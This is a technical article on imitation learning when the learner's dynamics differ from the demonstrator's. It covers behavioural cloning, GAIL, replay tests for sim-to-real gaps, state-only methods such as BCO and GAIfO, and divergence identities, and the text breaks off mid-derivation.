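# Imitation learning when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's

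## Why copied actions fail when the dynamics differ

Imitation learning is a family of methods that train an agent, the learner, from recordings of a demonstrator that can already perform the task. The demonstrator may be a person, a robot or an existing control program. Papers mostly call the demonstrator the "expert" and the learner the "imitator". The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, where it is simple to perform a good grasp but hard to write a numerical score for one.

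Much of the theory assumes that the demonstrator and learner have the same body and act in the same world, which is often untrue in practice. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, mention a self-driving car whose gear transmission differs slightly from that of the car used to record the demonstrations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, note that a robot may be unable to execute a human demonstrator's actions at all.

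### States, actions and dynamics

Gammelli and colleagues define a state as a minimal set of variables that, together with all later inputs, determines the system's future. For a cart on a straight rail, position and velocity are enough. An action is what the agent applies at one step, such as a force on the cart. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

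The dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability of each transition, or step, from state $s$ to next state $s'$ when action $a$ is taken. Under dynamics mismatch, the same action in the same state leads the demonstrator and the learner to different next states.

Each step may also carry a reward, a number that scores it. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. An imitation learner doesn't see the reward, but experimenters use the return afterwards to check how well the imitation went.

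### Behavioural cloning and GAIL

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a set of worked examples, with the state as the question and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) gives the objective in one line:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded state-action pairs and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, usually the weights of a neural network. Training raises the probability of the recorded action in each recorded state. The formula contains neither the next state nor the dynamics, so the objective stays the same even if the learner's body responds differently to an action.

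The other standard method compares behaviour as a whole, and for that it needs the notion of a visitation distribution: how often a policy visits each state, or each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the discounted version (papers also call it the occupancy measure):

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

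Their method, GAIL for short, trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator $D$, which receives a state-action pair and estimates whether it came from the demonstrator or the learner. If $D$ is close to 1 for the demonstrator's data, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

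where $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's visitation distribution and $\lambda H(\pi)$ is a bonus for keeping the policy random. (Ho and Ermon's own formula has $D$ the other way round, high for the learner.) Training alternates. The learner runs its current policy in the environment, the discriminator updates on the new data, and then a reinforcement-learning step moves the policy towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Apart from the bonus, the policy is minimizing a distance between the two visitation distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

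Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks, with the demonstrator and learner in the same simulated world. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated walking figure and the hardest of the tasks, GAIL matched the demonstrator, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, the reaching arm.

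A third approach, reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the demonstrator's reward and then trains a policy to maximize that estimate. This is attractive when the dynamics differ because the demonstrator's goal may still make sense for the learner even if the demonstrator's actions do not. GAIL grew out of this work but does not recover the reward function, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out.

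GAIL does at least run the learner in its own environment, so one might hope that it would find the right actions for the new dynamics by itself. The mathematics is discouraging. Ho and Ermon rely on a theorem that each visitation distribution over state-action pairs belongs to exactly one policy, so that matching the distribution amounts to recovering the policy. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) spells out the condition: the one-to-one relationship holds within a single environment. The reason is that a distribution must balance to be achievable. Visits to a state have to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere,

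$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a)$$

with $p_0$ as the distribution of starting states. The dynamics $P$ sit inside the constraint. Change them, and the demonstrator's distribution may no longer be one that any policy can produce.

Suppose the demonstrator's state-action distribution $\rho$ is still achievable under the learner's dynamics $P$. The theorem also gives the policy that produces it, $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. This quotient doesn't contain $P$, so it is still the demonstrator's policy. A learner can therefore match the distribution exactly only if the demonstrator's policy produces the same state visits under the learner's dynamics. A learner that needs different actions can't reduce the distance between the two distributions to zero, however long it trains, and will settle on a compromise.

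### A heavier cart

A cart of mass 1 stands at rest, and the demonstrator pushes it with force 1 for one second. Without friction, a constant force $F$ on a mass $m$ moves it $Ft^2/(2m)$ in time $t$, so the cart moves 0.5.

The learner's cart has mass 2. If the learner copies the demonstrated action, a force of 1 for one second, its cart moves 0.25. The action was recorded and copied accurately, but the force is too small for the heavier cart. A force of 2 would give it the same acceleration as the demonstrator's cart, and it would reach 0.5 in one second.

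Now let the learner's motor deliver at most 1.5. The best it can do in one second is 0.375. This is a different failure, because no choice of action will produce the demonstrated transition. The state at the end of that second is out of reach, and a correction that searches for a better action can only get closer to it. (The position 0.5 is not out of reach for good. At full force the cart gets there after about 1.15 seconds, moving at 0.87 where the demonstrator's cart moved at 1. Whether late and slow is good enough depends on the task.)

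The strong-motored version also shows where GAIL's compromise comes from. If the learner pushes with force 2, it visits the demonstrator's states, but the discriminator can distinguish its data by the forces, since the demonstrations contain no force of 2. If it pushes with force 1, the forces match, but the discriminator can distinguish its data by the positions and speeds. Training can trade one discrepancy against the other but can't remove both.

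### From one step to a whole trajectory

Errors in imitation can also accumulate, even when the learner and demonstrator have the same dynamics. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a cloned policy that picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the demonstrator visits. If no single step costs more than 1, the extra cost over $T$ steps can be as large as $T^2\epsilon$. Roughly, this is because a mistake can occur at any of the $T$ steps and may take the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it can keep making mistakes until the end. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, isolated mistakes would add 0.1 to the expected cost, while compounding mistakes can add as much as 10.

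The bound is lower if mistakes are recoverable. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, aims to reduce this error rate. The learner runs its policy, the demonstrator labels the visited states with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data so far.

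Foster and colleagues later showed that the extra cost need not grow quadratically with the length of the task. It grows only linearly if the learner uses the logarithmic objective above, the demonstrator is deterministic, one policy covers all time steps, and the learner's class of policies contains the demonstrator's. In their tests on a simulated walker, the loss, scaled to the length of the task, did not grow with that length. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs smooth, stable control problems in which the errors of simple policies grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns from fixed recordings alone can avoid this. These findings are compatible, because good results on one walker don't rule out much worse results on other problems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection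 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that the milder guarantees require a closeness to the demonstrator's policy that is not feasible to estimate in continuous control. Most robot tasks involve continuous control, so the pessimistic results are arguably more relevant here.

All of this concerns the learner's own mistakes, in the demonstrator's world. Dynamics mismatch adds an error that is there even at $\epsilon=0$. Let both carts receive force 1 for longer:

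| Seconds | Light cart | Heavy cart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Four times the duration gives sixteen times the gap, and the copying was flawless throughout.

The two sources of error also make each other worse. The guarantee for a cloned policy covers the states in the demonstrations. A learner with accurate predictions leaves those states only occasionally, but one with different dynamics leaves them immediately. The light cart passes position 0.25 at speed 0.71, while the heavy cart passes it at 0.5. The demonstrations don't include that position at the lower speed, so the policy has to extrapolate. DAgger does not solve this by itself, because its labels have to suit the learner's dynamics. A demonstrator who chooses actions for the light cart will keep recommending force 1.

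Imitation can still succeed when the dynamics differ, however. Suppose the demonstrator pushes a light cart forward with force 1 until it reaches position 0.5, then brakes with force 1, so that the cart stops at position 1 after two seconds. A heavy cart that replays these forces with the same timing stops at 0.5. If it instead chooses the force based on its position, it stops at 1 after 2.8 seconds, assuming the learned policy extends the rule to speeds absent from the demonstrations. In this case, feedback from the state compensates for part of the difference in dynamics. How much it compensates in general depends on the task and on what changed.

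### The Ant at half gravity

Gangwani and Peng opened their 2020 paper with an example that has the same structure as the cart but is a harder problem. They trained a walking policy under normal gravity for the Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and then ran the same policy at half gravity with no imitation step in between. Its return dropped so far that they judged direct transfer infeasible. This is the $\epsilon=0$ case because the policy was the demonstrator itself, so prediction error cannot explain the failure.

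They then gave GAIL demonstrations from the normal-gravity Ant. It did well when the learner also trained under normal gravity, and failed when the learner trained at half gravity. Copied actions can't have caused this failure, because the demonstrations contained only states. The discriminator had no forces to compare, so the learner was free to choose whatever actions suited half gravity. The obvious explanation is that the demonstrations included states a half-gravity Ant cannot reproduce, but adversarial training can also fail for other reasons, and the illustration doesn't show which was responsible.

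The same paper gives figures for a close relative of GAIL whose discriminator compares pairs of successive states. On the Ant, its average return fell from 3452 under equal gravity to 594 at half gravity. Another imitation method in the paper reached 1617 on the same half-gravity Ant, so a higher return was physically possible. The loss from halving gravity varied widely between bodies. A two-legged walker lost almost nothing (3122 to 2995), a one-legged hopper lost about a fifth, and a running robot called Half-Cheetah lost 70%. The size of a physical change is therefore a poor guide to how much it will reduce performance. The algorithms of 2020 are now old, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still lists changed dynamics among the settings where direct imitation may fail.

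## Finding out what differs and which data can be had

The half-gravity Ant's low return did not show why it failed. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends identifying the kind of gap before changing anything in robots trained in simulation, because each kind has its own remedy. The choice of method also depends on which data can be collected.

### Three arrangements

*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three sets of dynamics: the demonstrator's ($P_E$), those the learner trains under ($P_{\text{train}}$), and those the finished policy must work under ($P_{\text{deploy}}$). Standard imitation assumes all three are equal.

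When the demonstrator has another body and the learner can practise in its own, $P_E\neq P_{\text{train}}=P_{\text{deploy}}$. Even two robots of the same model can count as different bodies. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, mention mechanical faults, falling battery charge, a different floor surface and a heavier load as reasons they may respond differently. The learner can collect plenty of transitions from its own body by practising freely. Information about the demonstrator is usually scarcer, since a video shows roughly which states a person passed through but not the muscle forces. A resettable simulator of the learner's body helps but is not essential.

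When a policy trained in a simulator must work on a real robot, $P_{\text{train}}\neq P_{\text{deploy}}$. The policy can practice in the simulator without limit, starting from any state. Experimenters can also run it on the robot and log both states and actions, but this data is harder to collect. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to copy athletic movements from videos of people. They estimated that correcting all 23 joints would require more than 400 recorded motions. The motors overheated and two robots broke during collection, so they recorded 100 motions and corrected only the four ankle joints. They also needed a motion-capture system to measure the robot's position.

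Viano and colleagues studied a more restrictive case, in which the demonstrations come from the target environment but the learner can practise only in an inaccurate simulator, so $P_E=P_{\text{deploy}}\neq P_{\text{train}}$. Their learner had ten state-only demonstrations and no practice in the target environment, although they ran finished policies there to choose one setting. They compared the requirements of ten methods, including their own, and eight need access to the target environment during training.

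Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate case in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, where the learner had only 5,000 recorded target transitions and no further practice. A robot that takes 50 actions a second would produce that many in 100 seconds. Because the transitions include actions, they are far more useful for diagnosis than the same number of states alone.

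### The replay test

The basic test is to give the simulator and the real robot identical commands and compare their responses:

1. Run a policy on the real robot and log each state $s_t$, action $a_t$ and next state $s_{t+1}$. Viano and colleagues suggest a safe baseline policy for this. The log should include both the commanded and the executed action, since a difference between them points to the motors or their controllers.
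2. Set the simulator to $s_t$, apply $a_t$, and record the predicted next state $\hat s_{t+1}$.
3. Compute the error $e_t=s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}$ separately for each joint or other state variable.
4. Plot the errors against state and action, and against the phase of the task.
5. Repeat with longer stretches, resetting the simulator only at the start of each.

The policy makes no decisions during the replay, so its mistakes can't contribute to the error. If the demonstrator and learner have different bodies but the same state variables and controls, the same test can be done by replaying the demonstrator's recorded actions on the learner's body.

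State-only demonstrations don't record actions, so there are none to replay. One can still search in the simulator for the action that brings the learner closest to each recorded next state. If the remaining error is large, no available action reproduces the step. A small error is weak evidence that the dynamics match, because a heavy cart with a strong enough motor can reproduce the light cart's step exactly.

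Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the dynamics gap as an average,

$$G=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ is some measure of difference between the two predictions. This is a reasonable summary, but a diagnosis needs the plots as well. A small error everywhere and a large error during one brief contact can have the same average. The average also covers only the states and actions in the log, and a policy trained after the test may go elsewhere.

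The length of the replay matters too. Gao and colleagues logged actions in a second simulator, which stood in for reality, and replayed them in the simulator they trained in. The average error in body position was 19.5 mm for replays of 0.25 seconds, 33.3 mm for half a second and 80.8 mm for a full second. Tuning the centre of mass, the mass of the base and the joint controllers' gains lowered the one-second error only to 77.6 mm, whereas a learned correction to the actions lowered it to 37.9 mm. Most of the mismatch was apparently not in the parameters they tuned, although they searched only a limited set of values. At 0.25 seconds the learned correction made almost no difference (19.9 mm), so its benefit would not have shown up in short replays alone.

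The learned corrections also showed roughly where the mismatch was. They were larger in the legs than in the upper body, were largest around the ankles and knees, and differed between the left and right sides.

### What can spoil the test

Kappel, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment of Chunk-Based VLA Manipulation*, ran the test in the opposite direction, sending 200 simulated command sequences to a real Franka arm that was pushing cubes. The arm's path deviated from the simulated path by 0.93 cm on average, and by 3.30 cm at the worst point of a typical run. They place the largest deviations in the contact phase and suggest the cube's mass and the table's friction, neither of which they had measured, as causes. But the worst deviation was already 2.77 cm while the arm was reaching towards the cube, so contact seems to add only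 about half a centimetre. They acknowledge that their measure includes the tracking error of the arm's own controller. It also compares the shapes of the paths but not their timing, so it would not detect a pure delay.

They recommend open-loop replay only for quasi-static tasks, which are slow enough that momentum matters little. In a long replay, a small early error may make a walking robot fall, and everything after the fall is uninformative. Restarting the replay from a recorded state every fraction of a second avoids this.

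Errors in the starting state can also look like errors in the dynamics. *R2S-Eval* (2026) describes replays in which a slightly misplaced object changed the timing of contact and turned a real success into a simulated failure. Its procedure tries up to eight object positions and stops at the first success. This is useful for reconstructing a scene but would be a poor way to diagnose dynamics errors, because a wrong position could compensate for wrong friction. For diagnosis, it is better to keep the errors from every attempt.

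Some large errors have nothing to do with physics. *FactoryBench* (2026) reports 1,155 real episodes of a UR3 arm replayed in simulation. The joints were off by 3.65 degrees on average, but the median error in the tool's orientation was 2.6 radians, or about 149 degrees. Errors of that size in six joints can't add up to 149 degrees, so it's more likely that the two systems define the tool's orientation differently. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists coordinate frames, controller frequencies and calibration among the discrepancies that better modelling and a matching control interface can often reduce. These are worth checking before training anything. *RoboColiseum* (2026) keeps robot parameters, object parameters, control settings and observation calibration separate in its replays, which makes it easier to test one group at a time.

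### Reading the errors: the cart again

Suppose the simulator models the frictionless light cart. Under a force of 1 for one second, the real cart moves 0.25 instead of the predicted 0.5. A doubled mass would explain this, but so would a constant friction force of 0.5, or a delay of 0.29 seconds before the motor responds. Two more runs separate these explanations:

| Real cart | Force 1, 1 second | Force 2, 1 second | Force 1, 2 seconds |
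|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's prediction | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass of 2 | 0.25 (ratio 0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) |
| Friction of 0.5 | 0.25 (0.5) | 0.75 (0.75) | 1 (0.5) |
| Delay of 0.29 seconds | 0.25 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.46 (0.73) |

If the observed effect is consistently half the predicted one (0.25 instead of 0.5) across forces, durations and states, this suggests a uniform gain error. Doubled mass or a motor with half its stated strength would cause this, and these runs can't distinguish the two. The distinction hardly matters for correcting the actions, since doubling the force works in both cases if the motor can deliver it.

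If the ratio varies, a single multiplier is not enough. Friction takes a larger share of a small force than of a large one, and the cart won't move at all under a force of 0.4. Errors from contact usually depend on position, with accurate predictions until the cart touches something. Errors from a delay are largest just after the command changes. They can look random when plotted against the current state and action, because the response also depends on the previous action. Sorting the errors by previous action removes the apparent randomness.

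The ratio has to compare the effects of the action, not total movement. If both carts start at speed 1 and receive force 1 for a second, the light cart moves 1.5 and the heavy cart 1.25. The ratio of the distances is 0.83, although the heavy cart has twice the mass. The speeds increase by 1 and 0.5, which gives the correct ratio of 0.5.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes the two bodies have the same structure, and only physical parameters such as mass, friction or gravity differ. *ODRL* (2024), a set of simulated tests for learning across different dynamics, multiplies friction by factors from 0.1 to 5. If the simulator's equations are right, experimenters can estimate the correct parameter values from logged data, which is called system identification. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that this may fail when the equations are wrong, for instance when a simulator treats a flexible body as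 rigid. They also point out that a low battery reduces a motor's maximum torque, an effect that simulators rarely include. It would show up mainly in fast movements, so a replay of slow ones might miss it.

Changed joint limits make some motion patterns infeasible in the target, as *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In one of Qiao and colleagues' environments, the running Half-Cheetah's back thigh has only 1% of its normal range. A stronger command can't move a joint past its stop. The replay typically matches the log until the joint reaches the stop, and then the error jumps. If the logged policy never moves the joint that far, the test won't reveal the difference, so the log should include movements near the extremes the task requires.

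When body shape differs, it matters whether the state variables stay the same. ODRL resizes limbs and torsos without altering the state or action variables, so a demonstration can be replayed, but the same joint angles may put a foot somewhere else. Burnwal and colleagues reserve "morphologically different" for bodies with different state and action spaces, such as a wheeled robot learning from a legged one. Subtracting one state from the other is then meaningless until someone defines which features correspond.

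Detecting added randomness requires repeated trials. If the cart's wheels grip for the whole second in half the runs and slip for the whole second in the rest, it moves 0.5 or 0, averaging 0.25. That average matches the heavy cart's, but doubling the force on the slipping cart would produce 1 or 0. Viano and colleagues built a navigation task with this kind of problem, in which a step towards a low-reward area replaces the agent's chosen action with probability $\epsilon$. A sensible policy keeps its distance from that area, because no action can prevent a slip as it happens. Nobody can repeat a state exactly on a real robot, so the experimenter has to compare the spread of outcomes from similar states and allow for measurement noise.

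### How much mismatch is too much

It is hard to turn a measured mismatch into an expected loss of performance. Qiao and colleagues give a bound for a policy $\pi$ that runs in both source and target:

$$|J_{\text{target}}(\pi)-J_{\text{source}}(\pi)|\leq\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sup_{s,a}D_{\text{TV}}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two predictions of the next state, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, the factor in front is 19,800, but returns can differ by at most 200. The bound is therefore uninformative unless $D_{\text{TV}}$ is below about 0.01 for every state and action. For deterministic dynamics, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is 1 whenever the predictions differ, so the bound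 is the same for a cart that is 1% too heavy as for one that is twice as heavy. The replay test is much more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting the final return.

### From situation to method

The matches below are based on the data each method needs and the kind of error it can remove. They are starting points, and some projects will need more than one method.

| Situation | Data available | Candidate method | Reason |
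|---|---|---|---|
| Another body, same state variables, demonstrated states within reach | State-only demonstrations, free practice | Match the demonstrator's states | The learner can choose its own actions |
| Another body with different state variables | Demonstrations, and recordings that help relate the two bodies | Match shared features | Raw states are not comparable |
| Another body, some demonstrated moves out of reach | Demonstrations, practice or a resettable simulator | Discount infeasible transitions | No available action can reproduce them |
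| Simulator to robot, constant error ratio | A few logged real transitions with actions | System identification | A few corrected parameters may be enough |
| Simulator to robot, error varies by state | Logged real transitions with actions, a simulator | Grounded action transformation, or an action correction learned by reinforcement or imitation | The correction can vary with the state |
| Simulator to robot, some simulated moves have no real counterpart | A few thousand target transitions, free practice in the simulator | Penalize telltale transitions | The policy learns to avoid moves that work only in simulation |
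| Real demonstrations, inaccurate simulator | State-only demonstrations, little or no target access | Train against an adversary | Training needs no target samples |
| The target sometimes ignores the action | A simulator, a rough estimate of how often this happens | Train against an adversary | The policy learns to leave a safety margin |
| The demonstrated path no longer suits the goal | Demonstrations, permission to retrain in the target | Infer a reward | The goal may still apply where the path does not |

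## Matching the demonstrator's states instead of its actions

A state-only demonstration contains no forces, so a heavy cart with a strong motor is free to push twice as hard as the light cart did. One method works out suitable actions and clones them. Another rewards the learner for passing through the demonstrated states, whatever actions take it there.

### Inferring the missing actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, took the first route. Their method, BCO, relies on an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that leads from one given state to another. It has four steps:

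1. The learner acts at random and logs each state, action and next state.
2. A neural network learns to predict the action from the two states, by maximizing $\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i\mid s_i,s_{i+1})$ over the log.
3. For each pair of successive states in the demonstration, the network supplies the most likely action $\tilde a$.
4. Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the pairs $(s,\tilde a)$.

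Torabi and colleagues were thinking of online videos, which don't include a record of the actions. But the learner practices in its own body in step 1, so the inferred actions suit that body too. Suppose the demonstration shows the light cart going from rest to a speed of 1 in one second. In the heavy cart's practice log, a force of $F$ adds $F/2$ to its speed in that time, so the model infers a force of 2. If the heavy cart's motor can exert a force of at most 1.5, the log contains nothing like the demonstrated step and the model has to extrapolate. Methods for unreachable states address this problem.

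The inverse model doesn't depend on the task, so the learner can build it before seeing any demonstration and reuse it for later ones. It covers only the agent's own part of the state. For a robot arm, that would mean the joint angles but not the position of the object it is reaching for.

Random practice is a weak point because an Ant that moves its legs at random will rarely gallop, so its log contains little information about the transitions in a galloping demonstration. Torabi and colleagues therefore propose an iterative version, BCO($\alpha$), in which the learner runs its cloned policy, adds the new transitions to the log, refits the inverse model and clones again. $\alpha$ controls how much practice each round includes. With $\alpha=0$, the learner never practises after receiving the demonstration.

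There is also a subtler difficulty, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, pointed out. By Bayes' rule, the correct inverse model is

$$\rho_\pi(a\mid s,s')=\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\int P(s'\mid s,\bar a)\,\pi(\bar a\mid s)\,d\bar a}$$

and this contains the policy $\pi$ that collected the data. If only one action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the policy cancels out. If several do, as in a robotic hand whose joints can produce the same change of pose in countless ways, the model reflects whichever actions the practising policy preferred. BCO's network outputs a single mean for each continuous action, so it may average two workable actions into one that doesn't work.

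BCO also inherits the compounding errors of behavioural cloning, but it is still in use. For example, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, a 2026 robotics paper, starts from BCO and fits the inverse model to the robot's own dynamics.

### GAIfO: a discriminator on transitions

The second route does without inferred actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, kept GAIL's contest between policy and discriminator but gave the discriminator pairs of successive states. With $D$ close to 1 for the demonstrator's data, their objective is

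$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,s')]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1-D(s,s'))]$$

GAIfO reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and demonstrator's transition distributions, while GAIL reduces the divergence between their state-action distributions (*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, 2022). GAIfO also omits GAIL's entropy bonus to simplify the theory. The learner runs its policy, and the discriminator updates on the resulting transitions. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on a reward such as $-\log(1-D(s_t,s_{t+1}))$, the form used in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026).

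Matching transitions, unlike matching state-action pairs, doesn't tie the learner to the demonstrator's policy. Several policies can share one distribution over transitions, and Torabi and colleagues accept this because they care about a policy's effect on the environment. Write $P_L$ for the learner's dynamics and $P_E$ for the demonstrator's. A learner with the same starting states matches the transitions exactly if, in every state that the demonstrator visits,

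$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P_L(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\,P_E(s'\mid s,a)$$

The heavy cart with the strong motor can satisfy this by doubling its force, and the discriminator then can't distinguish it from the demonstrator. A learner can't satisfy it if its motor is too weak or if its body adds more randomness to each step than the demonstrator's behaviour contains.

GAIfO needs much more practice after the demonstration than BCO does, but its reward covers the states the learner reaches, including those it reaches by mistake, so errors are less likely to go uncorrected. This does not guarantee good results, since the GAIL variant that did so badly on Gangwani and Peng's half-gravity Ant also compared successive states.

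### States, transitions or state-action pairs

A discriminator can also receive single states, which is the least demanding option. According to Burnwal and colleagues, methods for differing dynamics usually do this, while methods for identical dynamics typically match transitions. This is because a learner with different dynamics may be able to visit the demonstrated states without being able to make the demonstrated transitions.

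*Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this on a grid where the demonstrator can move diagonally but the learner can only move horizontally or vertically. If the demonstrator takes five diagonal steps, it visits six cells. The learner needs ten steps to follow this path and visits eleven cells, including those six. None of the learner's transitions appears in the demonstration, but comparing states still favours this route over one that goes elsewhere, because more than half of its cells match.

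A drawback of matching the distribution of states is that it ignores their order. *State Alignment-Based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a demonstrator that completes 100 cycles of a movement while the learner completes 10. Suppose each cycle is one turn of a wheel, and both wheels turn for 1,000 time steps. The demonstrator's wheel turns 36 degrees per step and the learner's turns 3.6 degrees. Both spread their time evenly around the circle, so the distributions of angles roughly agree. But the pairs of successive angles are completely different, so a discriminator trained on transitions would easily tell them apart.

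The example only works if the state leaves out speed, because a single state containing both angle and speed is enough to distinguish the two wheels. In most simulated robots the state includes velocities, and position and velocity together largely determine the next position, so matching complete states is nearly as strict as matching transitions. A looser comparison, which might be useful if the learner is slower than the demonstrator, requires leaving out the velocities, and the learner then no longer imitates the demonstrator's pace.

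| What the learner matches | What it may change | Main risk when the dynamics differ |
|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | Nothing | The reward favours actions that have the wrong effect |
| Transitions | Actions | Some steps may be out of reach |
| States | Actions, and whatever order or pace the state variables don't record | The learner may visit the right states in the wrong way |

Ma and colleagues' own method, SMODICE, matches states without any practice at all. It uses a fixed log of the learner's transitions, with actions, of unknown quality. If $\rho_O$ is the visitation distribution of that log, scaled like the others to sum to 1, then

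$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)\big)\leq \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_O(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_O(s,a)\big)$$

where the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$. Reducing the first term on the right favours states that are commoner in the demonstration than in the log. The second term keeps the policy close to actions that the log contains. SMODICE minimizes the right-hand side in a form that yields a weight for every logged pair, then clones the learner's own logged actions with those weights. The theory assumes that the log covers every state the demonstrator visits. When the bodies differ, that assumption fails wherever the demonstrator reaches a state that the learner can't, though Ma and colleagues say the method doesn't need it in practice.

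### How the divergences are related

An identity makes the trade between these options precise. Let $\rho(s,a,s')$ be how often a policy visits $s$, takes $a$ and arrives in $s'$, scaled to sum to 1. This distribution factors in two ways:

$$\rho(s,a,s')=\rho(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)=\rho(s,s')\,\rho(a\mid s,s')$$

The chain rule for KL divergence turns a product of probabilities into a sum of divergences. Applying it to both factorizations, for learner and demonstrator, gives

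$$D_{sa}+D_{\text{dyn}}=D_{ss'}+D_{\text{inv}}$$

with

$$D_{sa}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a)\big),\qquad D_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_L(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_E(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$D_{ss'}=\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big),\qquad D_{\text{inv}}=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi(s,s')}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(\cdot\mid s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(\cdot\mid s,s')\big)\big]$$

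$D_{sa}$ and $D_{ss'}$ are the divergences between the two agents' distributions of state-action pairs and of transitions, respectively. $D_{\text{dyn}}$ is the difference in dynamics, averaged over what the learner does. $D_{\text{inv}}$ is the inverse dynamics disagreement, which measures how differently the two agents distribute their actions given the same step from $s$ to $s'$.

Yang and colleagues proved the special case in which both agents have the same dynamics, so $D_{\text{dyn}}=0$ and $D_{sa}=D_{ss'}+D_{\text{inv}}$. Since no term can be negative, matching state-action pairs also matches transitions, and state-only imitation falls short of state-action matching by exactly the inverse dynamics disagreement, $D_{\text{inv}}$. If each transition has only one possible action, $D_{\text{inv}}$ is also zero and the two objectives coincide. For other cases, they proposed reducing $D_{\text{inv}}$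 by minimizing an upper bound on it, which amounts to adding a bonus for varied states and actions.

With different dynamics, this reasoning breaks down. If the learner matches the demonstrator's transitions perfectly, $D_{ss'}=0$ and

$$D_{\text{inv}}=D_{sa}+D_{\text{dyn}}$$

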